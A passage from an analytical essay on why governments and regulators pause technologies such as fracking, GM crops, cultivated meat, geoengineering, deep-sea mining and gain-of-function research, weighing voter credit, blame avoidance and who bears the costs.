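Conservative politicians believed fracking would cost their party votes. Before the moratorium, about 200 parliamentary constituencies were possible fracking sites, and Conservatives held 93 of them. The Independent's *Tory MPs express fears that fracking will lose them next election* quotes one of these Conservatives, Lee Rowley of North East Derbyshire, as saying the issue "could change the outcome of any election". Three weeks before the moratorium, nearly 100 campaign groups warned Boris Johnson, then prime minister, that fracking would cost his party marginal seats. DrillOrDrop's *PM warned about electoral risk of growing opposition to fracking* (2019) reports that their evidence was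 a poll for the Conservative Environment Network, which wanted a ban. The poll put support for fracked gas below 30% in each of the party's 15 most marginal seats.

Average support for fracking across the 15 marginal seats in the poll was 24.9%, slightly above the national figure of 24.2%. Fracking was unpopular in these seats because it was unpopular almost everywhere, and the poll didn't show that swing voters cared about it more than anyone else.

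A 2015 ComRes poll for Greenpeace, which opposed fracking, asked 2,035 people how a candidate's support for fracking in their area would affect their vote. Energy Voice reported that 31% said they would be less likely to vote for the candidate, 13% said more likely, and 44% said it would make no difference. People tend to exaggerate the effect of a single issue when asked about it directly. About one in five Labour voters said they would be "much less likely" to vote for such a candidate, compared with one in ten Conservative voters, so many of the strongest opponents were not voters a Conservative candidate could lose.

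Suppose a Conservative candidate has 45% of the vote. One in ten of those supporters is 4.5% of all voters. If a fifth of that group actually left over fracking, the candidate would lose 0.9 points (0.45 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.009), or 1.8 points of the lead if they all went to the main rival. That would matter only in a very close seat. The one-fifth figure is invented, and the true share could easily be much smaller.

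The Conservatives were the only large party still supporting fracking before the November 2019 moratorium. The moratorium probably lost them very few votes, because people who wanted fracking had no friendlier large party to turn to. It also let ministers drop a plan to speed up approval of fracking sites. The plan had provoked a revolt among Conservative MPs and might not have passed.

PBS's *UK halts fracking ahead of election; some want permanent ban* (2019) reported that some critics called the decision an "election stunt". The Conservatives won the December election with a majority of 80 seats, but Brexit dominated the campaign. It moved large numbers of Labour voters to the Conservatives in northern England and the Midlands, where many of the 170 or so constituencies with drilling licenses were. Any difference between the party's gains in those constituencies and its gains elsewhere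 would therefore probably include some of Brexit's effect as well as any effect of the moratorium.

### Lifting the moratorium

In September 2022, on her third day as prime minister, Liz Truss announced that she would lift England's moratorium on fracking, providing a rare test of what happens when a government ends a pause. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February and gas was expensive, so the case for domestic gas was stronger than in 2019. But the science on which resuming depended had changed little. On the day the government formally lifted the moratorium, it published a British Geological Survey review concluding that forecasting earthquakes caused by fracking remained a scientific challenge.

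Conservative MPs from northern England protested, partly because the party's 2019 manifesto had promised not to support fracking unless science showed "categorically" that it was safe. IET's *Fracking ban lifted but Tories unsettled by seismic shift in policy* reported that Labour and the Liberal Democrats planned to campaign on the issue in key seats. On October 19 a House of Commons vote on fracking ended in chaos, and Truss resigned the next day. DrillOrDrop (2022) reported that her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium on his second day in office, citing the manifesto.

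The Truss episode is better evidence of how politicians judged the risk of lifting a pause than of whether voters punish governments for doing so. Her unfunded tax cuts had caused a financial crisis the day after the moratorium formally ended, and her party was already trying to remove her. Even with high gas prices, many MPs thought allowing fracking was more dangerous to them than keeping the pause, and the next prime minister agreed almost immediately. The 2019 promise had also made changing course riskier, because opponents could accuse the government of breaking its word as well as of causing earthquakes.

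The government, now Labour, is turning the pause into a ban. The Energy Independence Bill, introduced in November 2026, would effectively ban fracking, according to Travers Smith's *The Energy Independence Bill* (2026). The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's release for the bill's second reading in December, *Energy Secretary to protect Britain from “broken” energy system*, promotes savings on household bills and doesn't mention fracking. But ministers use the issue to attack opponents. In February 2026 the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, called Reform UK, a right-wing party that wants to allow fracking, "the political wing of the fracking industry" (*While Labour brings down your bills, Reform courts the fracking industry*). Labour seems to expect more political benefit from attacking a rival that supports fracking than from claiming credit for stopping it.

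### Who paid for the shale gas halts

Drilling companies and their investors bore the clearest costs in England. IGas, a British company, wrote off £10 million of shale gas exploration in 2021. The moratorium also made most of the 93 exploration licenses issued in 2015 nearly worthless to companies that wanted shale gas. The regulator later refunded license fees, at some cost to the public. Preston New Road was the country's only shale gas site, so the industry had hardly any workers when the government stopped it. Weaver's negativity bias implies that this is easier than stopping an established industry.

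Nobody has a reliable figure for the income England gave up. The British Geological Survey suggested in 2013 that shale under northern England might supply the country with gas for up to 50 years at current demand. Research published in August 2019 put the supply at five to seven years. Neither estimate shows that companies could have extracted the gas at a profit.

Poland is a better guide to what countries gave up by banning shale gas. Its government encouraged drilling, but test wells disappointed, the large foreign companies left, and Poland never developed a commercial shale industry. If other European countries had similar geology and costs, those that banned shale gas gave up much less than its supporters had promised. But a ban passed in 2011 still looked expensive to the government at the time, because nobody yet knew how the Polish wells would perform.

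New York's ban had a more obvious cost. Drilling continued in neighboring Pennsylvania, and landowners in New York's border counties could see people across the state line collecting royalties from the same rock formation. Those landowners could vote, and New York was the only one of the five cases in the table where the government waited until just after an election. One case can't establish that their votes affected the timing, though Cuomo had an incentive to wait.

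### Europe's moratorium on GM crops

GM crops are plants whose DNA has been altered directly, for example by adding a gene from another organism, often to help them survive weedkiller or resist insects. From October 1998 to May 2004 the EU approved no new GM products, a de facto moratorium that no law required. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing, and other governments went along.

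The United States, Canada and Argentina, all large exporters of GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" in its approvals and that six member states had banned particular GM crops without an adequate assessment of the risks. It did not rule on whether GM food was safe. Approvals had resumed by then, and any politicians who had gained from the moratorium had done so years earlier.

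In 2015 the EU gave each member country the right to ban the cultivation of GM crops that the EU had approved. Nineteen of the 28 members used this right, some for only part of their territory. Scotland's government, which had paused fracking that January, opted for a ban and cited the country's clean and green image, on which its food exporters rely.

The moratorium's most visible losers were American maize growers, who lost most of their European market because they planted varieties the EU had not approved. They couldn't vote in European elections, and Wilson's grid helps explain why that made the moratorium politically easy. European farmers lost access to seeds that might have cut their costs, but most had never used them. Spain, which did not opt out, grows nearly all of the EU's GM crop, an insect-resistant maize. European shoppers probably paid slightly more for some foods but couldn't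 tell how much.

### Why Europe and America diverged

From 1960 to 1990, the United States usually had stricter health, safety and environmental rules than Europe, including those on pesticides, car emissions and new drugs. After about 1990, the EU's rules were usually stricter. David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes this reversal in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), a summary of his book in The Regulatory Review. Fixed national temperaments can't explain a reversal that happened within a generation.

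Vogel identifies three related causes. First, Europeans became more worried about risks to health and the environment and demanded more from their governments, while Americans became more satisfied with existing rules. For example, in 1996, the year GM crops first reached world markets, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle.

Politicians' preferences also changed. In the United States, both parties had supported regulation until Republicans turned against it in the 1990s. In Europe, conservatives continued to support strict rules, and three countries with strong environmental movements (Sweden, Finland and Austria) joined the EU in 1995 (Vogel 2013, *How the United States Became a Regulatory Laggard*).

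Vogel's third cause is how the United States and Europe weigh two regulatory errors, approving a harmful product and delaying a good one. American law increasingly required strong scientific evidence of harm before regulators could act, which guards against delaying good products. Europe adopted the precautionary principle, which guards against approving harmful ones by letting regulators restrict a technology while its risks are still uncertain. By 2013, according to Vogel, 70% of processed food in the United States contained GM ingredients, compared with 5% in Europe.

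These causes are hard to separate because they reinforced one another. European politicians responding to public alarm wrote the precautionary principle into law, which made it easier to respond to the next alarm. Beinisch (2012), in *Book Review*, argues that Vogel understates the role of business lobbies. Vogel leaves a wider gap on the question of political credit, because he explains why politicians had an incentive to restrict GM crops but does not measure whether those who did won more votes.

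### How ministers voted in Brussels

Votes on GM crops in the Council of the EU, where ministers from each member government decide on laws, allow a more detailed test. Governments usually agree before they vote in the Council, so the records reveal little about their motives, but GM crops are an exception. Mühlböck and Tosun (2017), in *How EU member states have tried and failed to reach agreement*, studied how governments voted from 2004 to 2014 on requests to authorize GM products.

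One study of EU votes on GM products found that ministers were less likely to support authorization if the public in their country was more concerned about these products. Ministers from Green parties were more likely to vote against authorization, while those from agrarian parties, which represent farmers, voted according to the structure of their country's farm sector. Austria, Croatia, Cyprus, Greece and Luxembourg opposed every request, Finland supported every one, and many other countries changed position over time. The change may have followed a gradual shift in public opinion in France and a change of government in Ireland.

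Public opinion also affects government positions beyond GM crops. *Government responsiveness in the European Union* (Hagemann, Hobolt and Wratil, 2017) examined the Council's legislative votes more generally and found that governments respond to opinion at home, which it attributes to pressure from national elections. This supports the idea that politicians expect voters to notice their positions, or at least fear that an opponent will point them out.

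The Council's voting rules helped ministers avoid blame. Approving or rejecting a GM product required a qualified majority, currently 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Ministers never reached that majority in either direction, so decisions went back to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which authorized the products. Abstaining made rejection less likely, which in effect helped a product through, but a minister who abstained could still tell voters at home that the government had not decided anything. Large countries, including Germany, often abstained.

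In 2017 the Commission proposed to ignore abstentions when calculating the majority, which would have made abstaining less useful as a tactic. Mühlböck and Tosun thought governments were unlikely to adopt the proposal in that form. Ministers who benefit when it is unclear who is responsible for a decision have little reason to vote for clearer rules.

### Farmers or voters?

Some critics think governments restricted GM crops mainly to protect farmers from foreign competition and used safety concerns as a respectable excuse. Giovanni Tagliabue, for example, has described EU law on GM crops as lying between nonsense and protectionism. If he is right, the moratorium is weak evidence that precaution wins votes, because politicians may have been serving a well-organized lobby.

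The simplest protectionist explanation doesn't fit the EU's policy on GM crops. The EU still imports large amounts of GM soy for animal feed, while most member states don't let their own farmers plant GM seeds. A government that wanted to protect its farmers would keep out foreign GM produce and let its own farmers grow the crops.

Farm interests may help explain European bans on GM crops. Many European farms are small, so they gain less than large American ones from seeds that save labor. Many also sell food on its reputation for being natural, which a ban protects at little cost to them. But livestock farmers need cheap feed, so imports of GM soy continue. The behavior of agrarian ministers in the Council also suggests that farm interests matter.

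But voter pressure can also explain the exception for animal feed, so the exception doesn't settle the argument. EU rules don't require a label on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed, so shoppers rarely learn about it. Bueno de Mesquita's model of visible and invisible security measures suggests that a government responding to voters would restrict what voters can see and neglect the rest.

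Public concern was enough to produce restrictions on fracking in Europe, even though no large industry there obviously stood to gain from a ban in the way that farmers might gain from a ban on GM crops. Farm interests therefore probably explain the details of Europe's GM rules, such as which imports continued, better than they explain why governments restricted GM crops at all.

### Relaxing the rules for gene editing

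The EU has loosened its rules for newer techniques that make precise changes to a plant's own DNA. The European Parliament adopted the law in June 2026, and most of it will apply from July 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026). Plants with changes that could have arisen through conventional breeding, known as NGT-1 plants, will be exempt from most GM rules. Plants with more complex changes, known as NGT-2, will still need a risk assessment and authorization, and countries may still ban their cultivation.

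The law keeps much of what made the old restrictions popular. Plants that tolerate weedkiller or produce their own insecticide, the traits most American GM crops carry, can't qualify as NGT-1. Parliament had requested this exclusion, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. In its announcement, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), Parliament promotes the law as a way to make European farmers more competitive and less dependent on imports. This somewhat supports the farm-interest explanation, since the EU relaxed its rules when it expected its own farmers to gain.

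The Council vote in April 2026 was close. The Council of the EU recorded that Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. Austria argued that dropping risk assessments for NGT-1 plants violated the precautionary principle, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques*. The 18 countries in favor represented 66.59% of the EU's population, according to *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs* by Inf'OGM, a French outlet that campaigns against GM crops. The threshold was 65%, so the law would have failed if one country the size of Portugal had switched sides. Because the law needed a majority in favor, Germany's abstention this time had the same effect as a vote against.

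Cyprus, Greece and Luxembourg, which had opposed every GM authorization from 2004 to 2014, all supported the new law. Their governments may have accepted that gene editing is safer, or expected voters to be less angry about plants that breeders could in principle have produced without it. From 2028, bags of seed will be labelled "NGT-1", but foods made from the crop, such as bread, will not.

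## Pauses that cost the adopting government little

Scotland's fracking moratorium and many of Europe's bans on growing GM crops stopped things that few local people were doing. The people who lose from such pauses live abroad or work in an industry that barely exists, so a politician can take a popular position and lose almost nothing. If governments mostly halt technologies of this kind, voters' approval of past pauses is a poor guide to how they would react to one that caused large losses at home.

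However, many examples of politically easy pauses wouldn't prove that governments look for easy targets. Precautionary pauses usually come early in a technology's life, when it has few workers or customers, so a government that cared only about safety would also halt mostly small industries. Better evidence comes from how the same government treated established industries and how much effort it put into publicizing the pause.

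### Cultivated meat

Companies make cultivated meat by growing animal cells, without slaughtering animals. In November 2023 Italy became the first country to ban its production, distribution and import, according to Chemistry World's *Italy bans cultivated meat products*. Offenders face fines of €10,000 to €60,000.

Coldiretti, Italy's largest farming association, had lobbied for the ban, and half a million people, about 1% of Italian adults, had signed a petition to protect natural food, Farm Weekly reported. The agriculture minister, Francesco Lollobrigida, claimed to be defending jobs and health against multinationals, and promised that under this government there would "never be synthetic food on Italians' tables". The promise was easy to keep because synthetic food was not yet on sale in Italy.

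Florida followed in May 2024. Governor Ron DeSantis signed the law at a cattlemen's arena, behind a podium with the words "Save Our Beef", according to FOX 35 Orlando's *DeSantis*. He said the state was "fighting back against the global elite's plan" to make people eat insects and meat from a petri dish (Florida Governor's Office, 2024). Fortune (2024) noted that nobody was selling lab-grown meat. An opinion article, Scientific American's *Florida's Beef with Lab-Grown Meat Is Evidence-Free*, found no sign of a threat to the American beef market.

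DeSantis clearly wanted people to notice the ban. But term limits barred him from running for governor again in 2026, so any political reward would have had to be higher standing among Republicans, which is harder to measure than votes.

The Texas law is closer to a precautionary pause, because it runs for two years from September 1, 2025. Governor Greg Abbott's press secretary said it would protect the cattle industry and consumers and allow time for further research, according to The Dallas Express. Carl Ray Polk Jr., president of the Texas & Southwestern Cattle Raisers Association, told The Texas Tribune (2025) that the law was "a preemptive position for us". His association backed the bill, arguing that nobody had done long-term health studies. Ranchers founded the association in 1877 to fight cattle theft, and it has influenced the state legislature ever since, according to Food Safety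 News (2025).

One restaurant in Texas, a sushi restaurant in Austin, was selling a cultivated product (salmon) before the ban began.

In Wilson's grid, these bans are client politics. They protect ranchers and farmers from a future competitor, while the losses fall on shoppers who have never tasted the product and on companies that mostly operate elsewhere. The research argument in Texas may be sincere, but a government worried only about health would have had little reason to mention the cattle industry first.

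### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by releasing sulfur particles high in the atmosphere. In 2022 a Californian start-up, Make Sunsets, released some in Baja California without getting Mexico's permission or consulting local people. In mid-January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry, Semarnat, announced in *Experimentation with solar geoengineering will not be allowed in Mexico* (2023) that it would prohibit such experiments, citing the precautionary principle.

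According to Biermann (2023), who welcomed the ban, the company claimed two balloon flights and planned at least three more, each carrying between 10 and 500 grams of particles. Five flights would have released at most 2.5 kilograms in total. Mexico had no geoengineering industry to object, and the company was foreign and had not asked permission. Carabajal and co-authors write that Mexico announced an intention to ban experiments, which takes even less political effort than passing a law.

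The American state bans had even less activity to stop. In April 2024 Tennessee banned the release of chemicals into the atmosphere for geoengineering. State Affairs' *Clear skies ahead?* (2024) reported that the bill's sponsors privately said their real target was "chemtrails", a conspiracy theory that the government sprays mind-altering chemicals from aircraft. Opponents worried that the law would also catch cloud seeding, a method of making rain.

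Governor Bill Lee signed the bill "quietly", so he probably did it to avoid angering the bill's supporters with a veto rather than to claim credit. Signing it annoyed almost nobody. The legislators who sponsored it had more to gain, since they could tell believers in chemtrails that they had acted.

Florida's 2025 law does impose some burdens on government. According to the Florida Senate summary, publicly owned airports must report every month on any aircraft equipped for weather modification, or lose state transportation money. The environment department must run an online form for residents to report suspicious activity, and it loses its authority to study weather modification. Losing that authority makes the pandering problem worse. A state that stops its own research is less likely to find out whether the ban was necessary, so its politicians run less risk of voters learning that it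 wasn't.

### Deep-sea mining and reputation abroad

Some companies want to mine the deep ocean floor for metals such as nickel, cobalt and copper. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), which has more than 170 members, regulates mining in international waters and is still writing the rules for commercial extraction. Palau, Fiji, Samoa and the Federated States of Micronesia started an alliance for a moratorium. Oceans North (2024), a conservation group, reports that 28 more states had joined by August 2024, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) gives a total of 46 by July 2026.

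Most voters will never hear that their country joined this list, so the reward is more likely to be a better reputation with other governments and environmental groups. Governments also give up little by joining, because nobody is mining these waters commercially and most of the 46 countries on the list have no company waiting to start.

A few governments that support a pause on deep-sea mining do have something to lose. France holds exploration contracts with the International Seabed Authority (ISA). When it called for a ban in 2022, Singapore, the Cook Islands and Nauru rejected the idea and questioned those contracts, according to the French think tank IRIS. Norway, India, Russia and Argentina called the position extreme. Brazil gave up its contract. Southern Fried Science, a marine science blog, expected France and Germany to keep their contracts until they expired and not to apply for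 more. France's case suggests that a government gets less credit abroad for demanding restraint if it keeps its own option to mine.

Those who want a moratorium may get much of what they want without persuading their opponents. The chair of the ISA's technical commission reported in July 2026 that many contractors had spent far less on exploration than they projected. The contractors blamed the lack of rules for extraction. As in Weaver's stalemate, when companies need a license, governments' failure to agree on rules has much the same effect as a pause.

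The United States never joined the treaty that created the ISA and is moving toward seabed mining on its own. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, expected a decision on its American permit by mid-December 2026, and its shares rose 13% on the morning it said so, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). In June the governor of Guam, a United States territory, signed a ban on seabed mining with fines of $50,000. The ban let Guam's leaders take a position on mining, but it applies only within three miles of the shore, where no one was proposing to mine. Guam has no power over the federal seabed beyond, where Washington is considering leases, as The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) explains.

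### Norway's budget deals

Norway is a harder test because it had companies that wanted to start mining. On January 9, 2024, its parliament voted to open about 280,000 square kilometers of its continental shelf to seabed mining. The four largest parties, Labour, the Conservatives, the Centre Party and the Progress Party, voted in favor, according to The Local. Green Minerals (2024), one of the companies hoping to mine there, reported the vote as 80 to 20.

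The European Parliament (2024) soon criticized Norway's decision in a resolution, noting that the country was a founding member of an international panel for a sustainable ocean economy. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, replied that the talk in the parliament didn't match reality, and his government kept planning to issue its first licenses in the first half of 2025.

Criticism had not stopped the licensing, which four-fifths of parliament supported, but a budget negotiation did. Labour and the Centre Party governed with 76 of 169 seats, nine short of a majority, and relied on the Socialist Left Party (SV), which had 13. On December 1, 2024, SV agreed to support the budget on condition that the government issue no seabed licenses in 2025. "We have used our negotiating power to stop licensing," its leader, Kirsti Bergstø, told reporters, according to Bloomberg (2024).

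SV could do this because Labour wanted mining but needed a budget much more, and had probably worked out that few of its own voters would be angry about the delay. In coalition bargaining, a government may pause a technology because it needs another party's support to pass its budget. The voting rule given earlier leaves out this reason, which can produce a pause even if the public is indifferent and the governing party gets no credit.

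SV wanted credit for the pause, but it was also partly protecting its existing reputation on the environment. That autumn Nature and Youth, an environmental organization, had warned that SV would lose its green reputation if it accepted a budget that included seabed mining, according to newsinenglish.no's *Budget pact delays deep sea mining*. The agreement also let each side describe the result to its own supporters. *Norway Halts Deep-Sea Mining Plans* (Fouche and Adomaitis, 2024) quotes Bergstø as saying "We are stopping plans to open mining on the sea bed" and Støre as calling it "a postponement".

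In the same budget deal, SV, a small party, halted seabed mining before it had started, while the deal raised carbon fees on offshore oil and gas but left that industry running. Oil made Norway rich and still employs many people, whereas the seabed companies typically consisted of an entrepreneur and a handful of geologists, according to SpaceWar. This is about the most direct evidence that politicians target industries that are politically easy to halt, though SV may simply have thought a ban on oil was too much to ask for.

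Voters didn't visibly reward SV. In the September 2025 election its share fell from 7.6% to 5.6% and it lost four of its 13 seats, while Labour, which had wanted to mine, gained. Engelstad (2025) doesn't mention seabed mining in *Norway Election*, a detailed account of a campaign that focused mostly on the wealth tax and tactical voting. She thinks SV lost votes to the Red Party on its left and to the Greens. The halt may have saved SV from a worse result, but nobody has estimated that effect the way Meyer and Schoen did for Germany's Christian Democrats.

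The election made small parties more powerful. Labour won 53 seats and governed alone, but a majority takes 85, so it needed 32 of the 35 votes held by the Socialist Left, Centre, Red and Green parties. Any one of the four could deny it a majority by withdrawing support. In December 2025, Labour and the four parties agreed to issue no licenses until the parliamentary term ends in 2029 (Gilliver, 2025). They also cut public funding for mapping seabed minerals.

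A state secretary in the energy ministry told Mongabay (2025) that "our policy is unchanged" and that the deal was only a budget compromise. United Nations experts praised Norway's "precautionary pause", according to JURIST's *UN commends Norway decision to halt issuance of deep-sea mining licences*. The government thus received praise abroad for a pause that it told Norwegians it hadn't really wanted. Haldis Tjeldflaat Helle of Greenpeace expects the pause to outlast 2029 because deep-sea mining is "not a winning issue in Norwegian politics". No party gained much from starting the pause, but if she is right, it may last because ending it offers little political gain.

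### What Norway gave up

Green Minerals' shares fell 40% after the first halt, according to *Norway forced to pause Arctic seabed mining plans*, and the company later cut its costs by 80%. Loke Marine Minerals, a rival, went bankrupt within months. In December 2025 Green Minerals (2025) complained that the government had let "minority parties" block a majority decision and said it would look for projects elsewhere. Adepth, the third Norwegian start-up, also shifted its focus abroad.

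The halt was only one cause of these losses. *Major Deep Sea Mining Company Goes Bankrupt*, a Greenpeace account published by Scoop, reports that Loke was already struggling to raise money in November 2024, before the deal, and that the company said potential investors were "not immune" to public resistance to seabed mining.

The minerals may not have been worth much either, though the government had called them "substantial" in 2023. Wilson Center's *Norway's Supposed Arctic Seafloor Treasures* looked at 60 samples from one of the best-known deposits, Mohns Treasure, and found a median copper content of 0.48% and an average of 0.92%. A tonne of that rock holds five to nine kilograms of copper, worth roughly $40 to $80 before the cost of lifting it from the bottom of the Greenland Sea. The samples came only from known mineral sites, so the surrounding seabed is probably poorer.

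### A pause on virus research

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter viruses to learn what might make them more dangerous or more contagious. On October 17, 2014, after a series of safety lapses at United States government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for certain experiments of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS. The National Institutes of Health gave grant applicants the details in a notice, *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). The pause was meant to last while officials weighed the risks and benefits.

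The pause affected 21 ongoing projects, and officials later exempted 10 of them, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. It hurt a few laboratories and may have benefited everyone who might have caught an escaped virus. The government introduced it 18 days before the midterm elections, an excellent time to seek votes, but did so through a notice that almost nobody except scientists had reason to read.

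The desire to avoid blame explains the pause better than the desire to claim credit. If a virus had escaped from a federally funded laboratory just after the government had admitted to accidents in its own, officials would have found the funding very hard to defend. The accidents made harm seem more likely and raised the penalty for ignoring the risk, while halting 21 projects lost the government almost no votes. Officials may also have been worried about the viruses themselves.

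The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department published a framework for deciding which risky experiments to fund. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that experts welcomed the change, although some said it left important questions open, such as how to publish dangerous findings responsibly. Burki found scientists divided over whether the research was worth the risk. The government restarted the work despite this disagreement, and the public was still not organized to punish it for doing so.

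### Technologies that never appear

A pause may cost a government more than it can see at the time, as opponents of the meat bans argue. Francesca Gallelli of the Good Food Institute Europe, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat, said that Italy had cut itself off from the economic opportunities of a growing industry, according to FoodNavigator's *Italian gov't bans cultivated meat, restricts plant-based meat labelling* (2023). Her organization has an interest in the matter, but her point is fair. Critics also argue that cultivated meat could reduce greenhouse gas emissions.

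If there is a 5% chance that cultivated meat would eventually be worth €2 billion a year to a country that allowed it, banning it permanently has an expected cost of €100 million a year (0.05 × €2 billion). Ministers and voters will see the current sales, which are zero, rather than this expected cost.

How much a country actually loses from a ban depends a lot on what other governments do. If only one country bans the product, companies will develop it elsewhere, and that country can lift its ban later and buy what they make. It loses some local jobs and some years of use. If most large markets close, investors will stop paying for development and nobody gets the product. Each government could then accurately say that its own ban had made little difference.

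Researchers could measure part of a ban's cost by comparing investment, new companies and patents before and after it, both in places that banned the technology and in similar places that didn't. Cultivated meat in the American states is a suitable case, because Texas was only the seventh state to restrict it and many others remain for comparison. But a company that moves from Florida to Georgia widens the gap between those states by two companies, although the country has lost none. Researchers would have to count such moves separately.

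Share prices, such as those of the mining companies, provide earlier evidence, but they reflect only what investors expect to earn, not gains to customers or harm to the environment. Results from companies that mine the seabed would be a better test. Norway will appear to have given up more by pausing than it does now if The Metals Company gets its permit and makes money without much damage, but the pause will seem well worth it if the company fails or wrecks the ocean floor.

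These methods work poorly for geoengineering because nobody would sell its main benefit, a cooler planet. An estimate would require climate models and a guess at how many years of delay a ban on experiments had caused. For the virus research, one could compare the results of the 11 projects that stayed halted with those of the 10 that officials exempted, but officials presumably exempted the projects they thought most useful.

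### Counting pauses that worked

Nearly every case in this section would appear on a list of pauses that governments adopted without being punished. Suppose governments had adopted 50 pauses, 40 that sacrificed little and 10 that halted a large industry, and had escaped punishment for 36 of the first group and 4 of the second. They would have escaped punishment 80% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time when they halted a large industry. The 40% rate is the relevant one for a government considering such a halt, and it rests on ten cases, which governments chose partly because they thought they would escape punishment.

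Entries on such a list are also less independent than they look. Indiana and Texas passed similar two-year halts on cultivated meat within weeks of each other, and livestock interests pushed for several of the state bans. When seven states adopt much the same policy under similar pressure, they provide closer to one independent observation than seven.

A pause can also be called a success if it stopped something. Tennessee's law presumably stopped nothing, since there were no geoengineering releases in the state before it passed. Norway's halt did stop companies that were ready to bid, though its government says it hasn't changed its mind.

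Ranking pauses by the sales and jobs that existed when each one began would deal with much of this problem. For the reasons above, it would understate what a country might have gained without the pause, but no voters depend on those gains yet. Germany's seven reactors would be near the top, and the balloons in Baja California would be near the bottom.

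## Pauses ordered by regulators: vaccines, ChatGPT in Italy and driverless cars

Unelected officials order many pauses. A medicines agency can stop a vaccination campaign overnight, and a motor-vehicle department can order driverless cars off a freeway. These officials can still lose their budgets, powers or jobs if a decision goes badly. They also often halt products that people already use, whereas almost nobody was eating cultivated meat or mining the seabed when legislatures stopped both activities.

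### Wrongful approval and wrongful delay

A regulator can err by approving a harmful new product or by delaying a good one. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, approves a drug that damages the heart, the injured patients can be identified, and they have medical records and lawyers. If it delays a drug that would have prevented heart attacks, the families of people who die never learn that a drug awaiting approval might have saved them. According to *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a critical account of the agency, wrongful approvals also correct themselves because injuries expose the harmful drug, but wrongful delays don't.

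Suppose a drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 10% chance of killing 500 people a year. Approving it saves 850 lives a year on average (0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 500). Suppose also that the public blames the agency for every death the drug causes but for only one in twenty of the deaths that a delay causes. The agency would then be blamed for an average of 50 deaths a year if it approves the drug (0.1 × 500) and 45 if it delays (0.9 × 1,000 × 0.05), so an agency that wants to avoid blame will delay.

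Some critics of the FDA think this describes the agency well. *Drug Kingpin*, a hostile review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's work, argues that regulators' instinct is to delay or block any technology that makes them vaguely uneasy. Carpenter's own theory is broader. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that the FDA's reputation is the main source of its power and also one of the main limits on it. Companies, doctors, judges and legislators defer to the agency because they believe it is expert, honest, protective of patients and careful to follow proper procedures. The agency therefore guards those beliefs, but a decision that strengthens one can weaken another.

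On this theory, a delay can bring an agency credit as well as protect it from blame. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. Other countries allowed it, and thousands of babies there were born with severely malformed limbs. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in 1962, and Congress strengthened the agency's powers the same year. Kelsey got credit for preventing this harm because Americans could see it in the countries that had sold the drug.

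Most delays have no such comparison. Carpenter says in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter offers a piercing analysis of the FDA* that companies sometimes abandon a promising drug halfway through testing because they expect the FDA to refuse it, and that the press rarely reports this.

But agencies are punished for delay when the people waiting know they are waiting. In October 1988, AIDS patients and their supporters protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency announced quicker procedures that month. In the invented example, if patient groups made one in ten of the deaths from delay visible instead of one in twenty, the agency would be blamed for 90 of those deaths instead of 45, and it would approve the drug.

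Since 1992 the FDA has also had deadlines for reviewing drugs. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter says that as a deadline approaches, investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in, and reviewers want to avoid their criticism. He worries that deadlines push reviewers into mistakes, and wants Congress to fund more staff instead of relying on speed alone. Regulators can therefore face pressure to approve a product as well as to delay it, depending on which groups are paying attention.

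A regulator that halts a product already on sale faces a group that a drug reviewer usually doesn't, because the product's users notice immediately.

### AstraZeneca's vaccine

In March 2021 most of Western Europe stopped using AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine within about a week, after reports of blood clots in recipients. The sequence below comes mainly from Medical Xpress' *Countries halting AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021) and The Local's *Which countries in Europe have suspended AstraZeneca vaccinations?* (2021).

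| March 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Austria stopped using one batch after a 49-year-old nurse died. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg stopped using the same batch. |
| 11 | Denmark suspended the vaccine entirely, and Iceland and Norway followed the same day |
| 14 | Ireland and the Netherlands suspended it |
| 15 | Germany, France, Italy and Spain suspended it |
| 18 | The European Medicines Agency (EMA) declared it safe and said its benefits outweighed its risks |

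By March 16, 17 of the EU's 27 members had suspended the vaccine, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. The EMA had counted 30 cases of clotting among about five million recipients, no more than it would expect among five million people who had not had the vaccine. The World Health Organization recommended continuing to use it.

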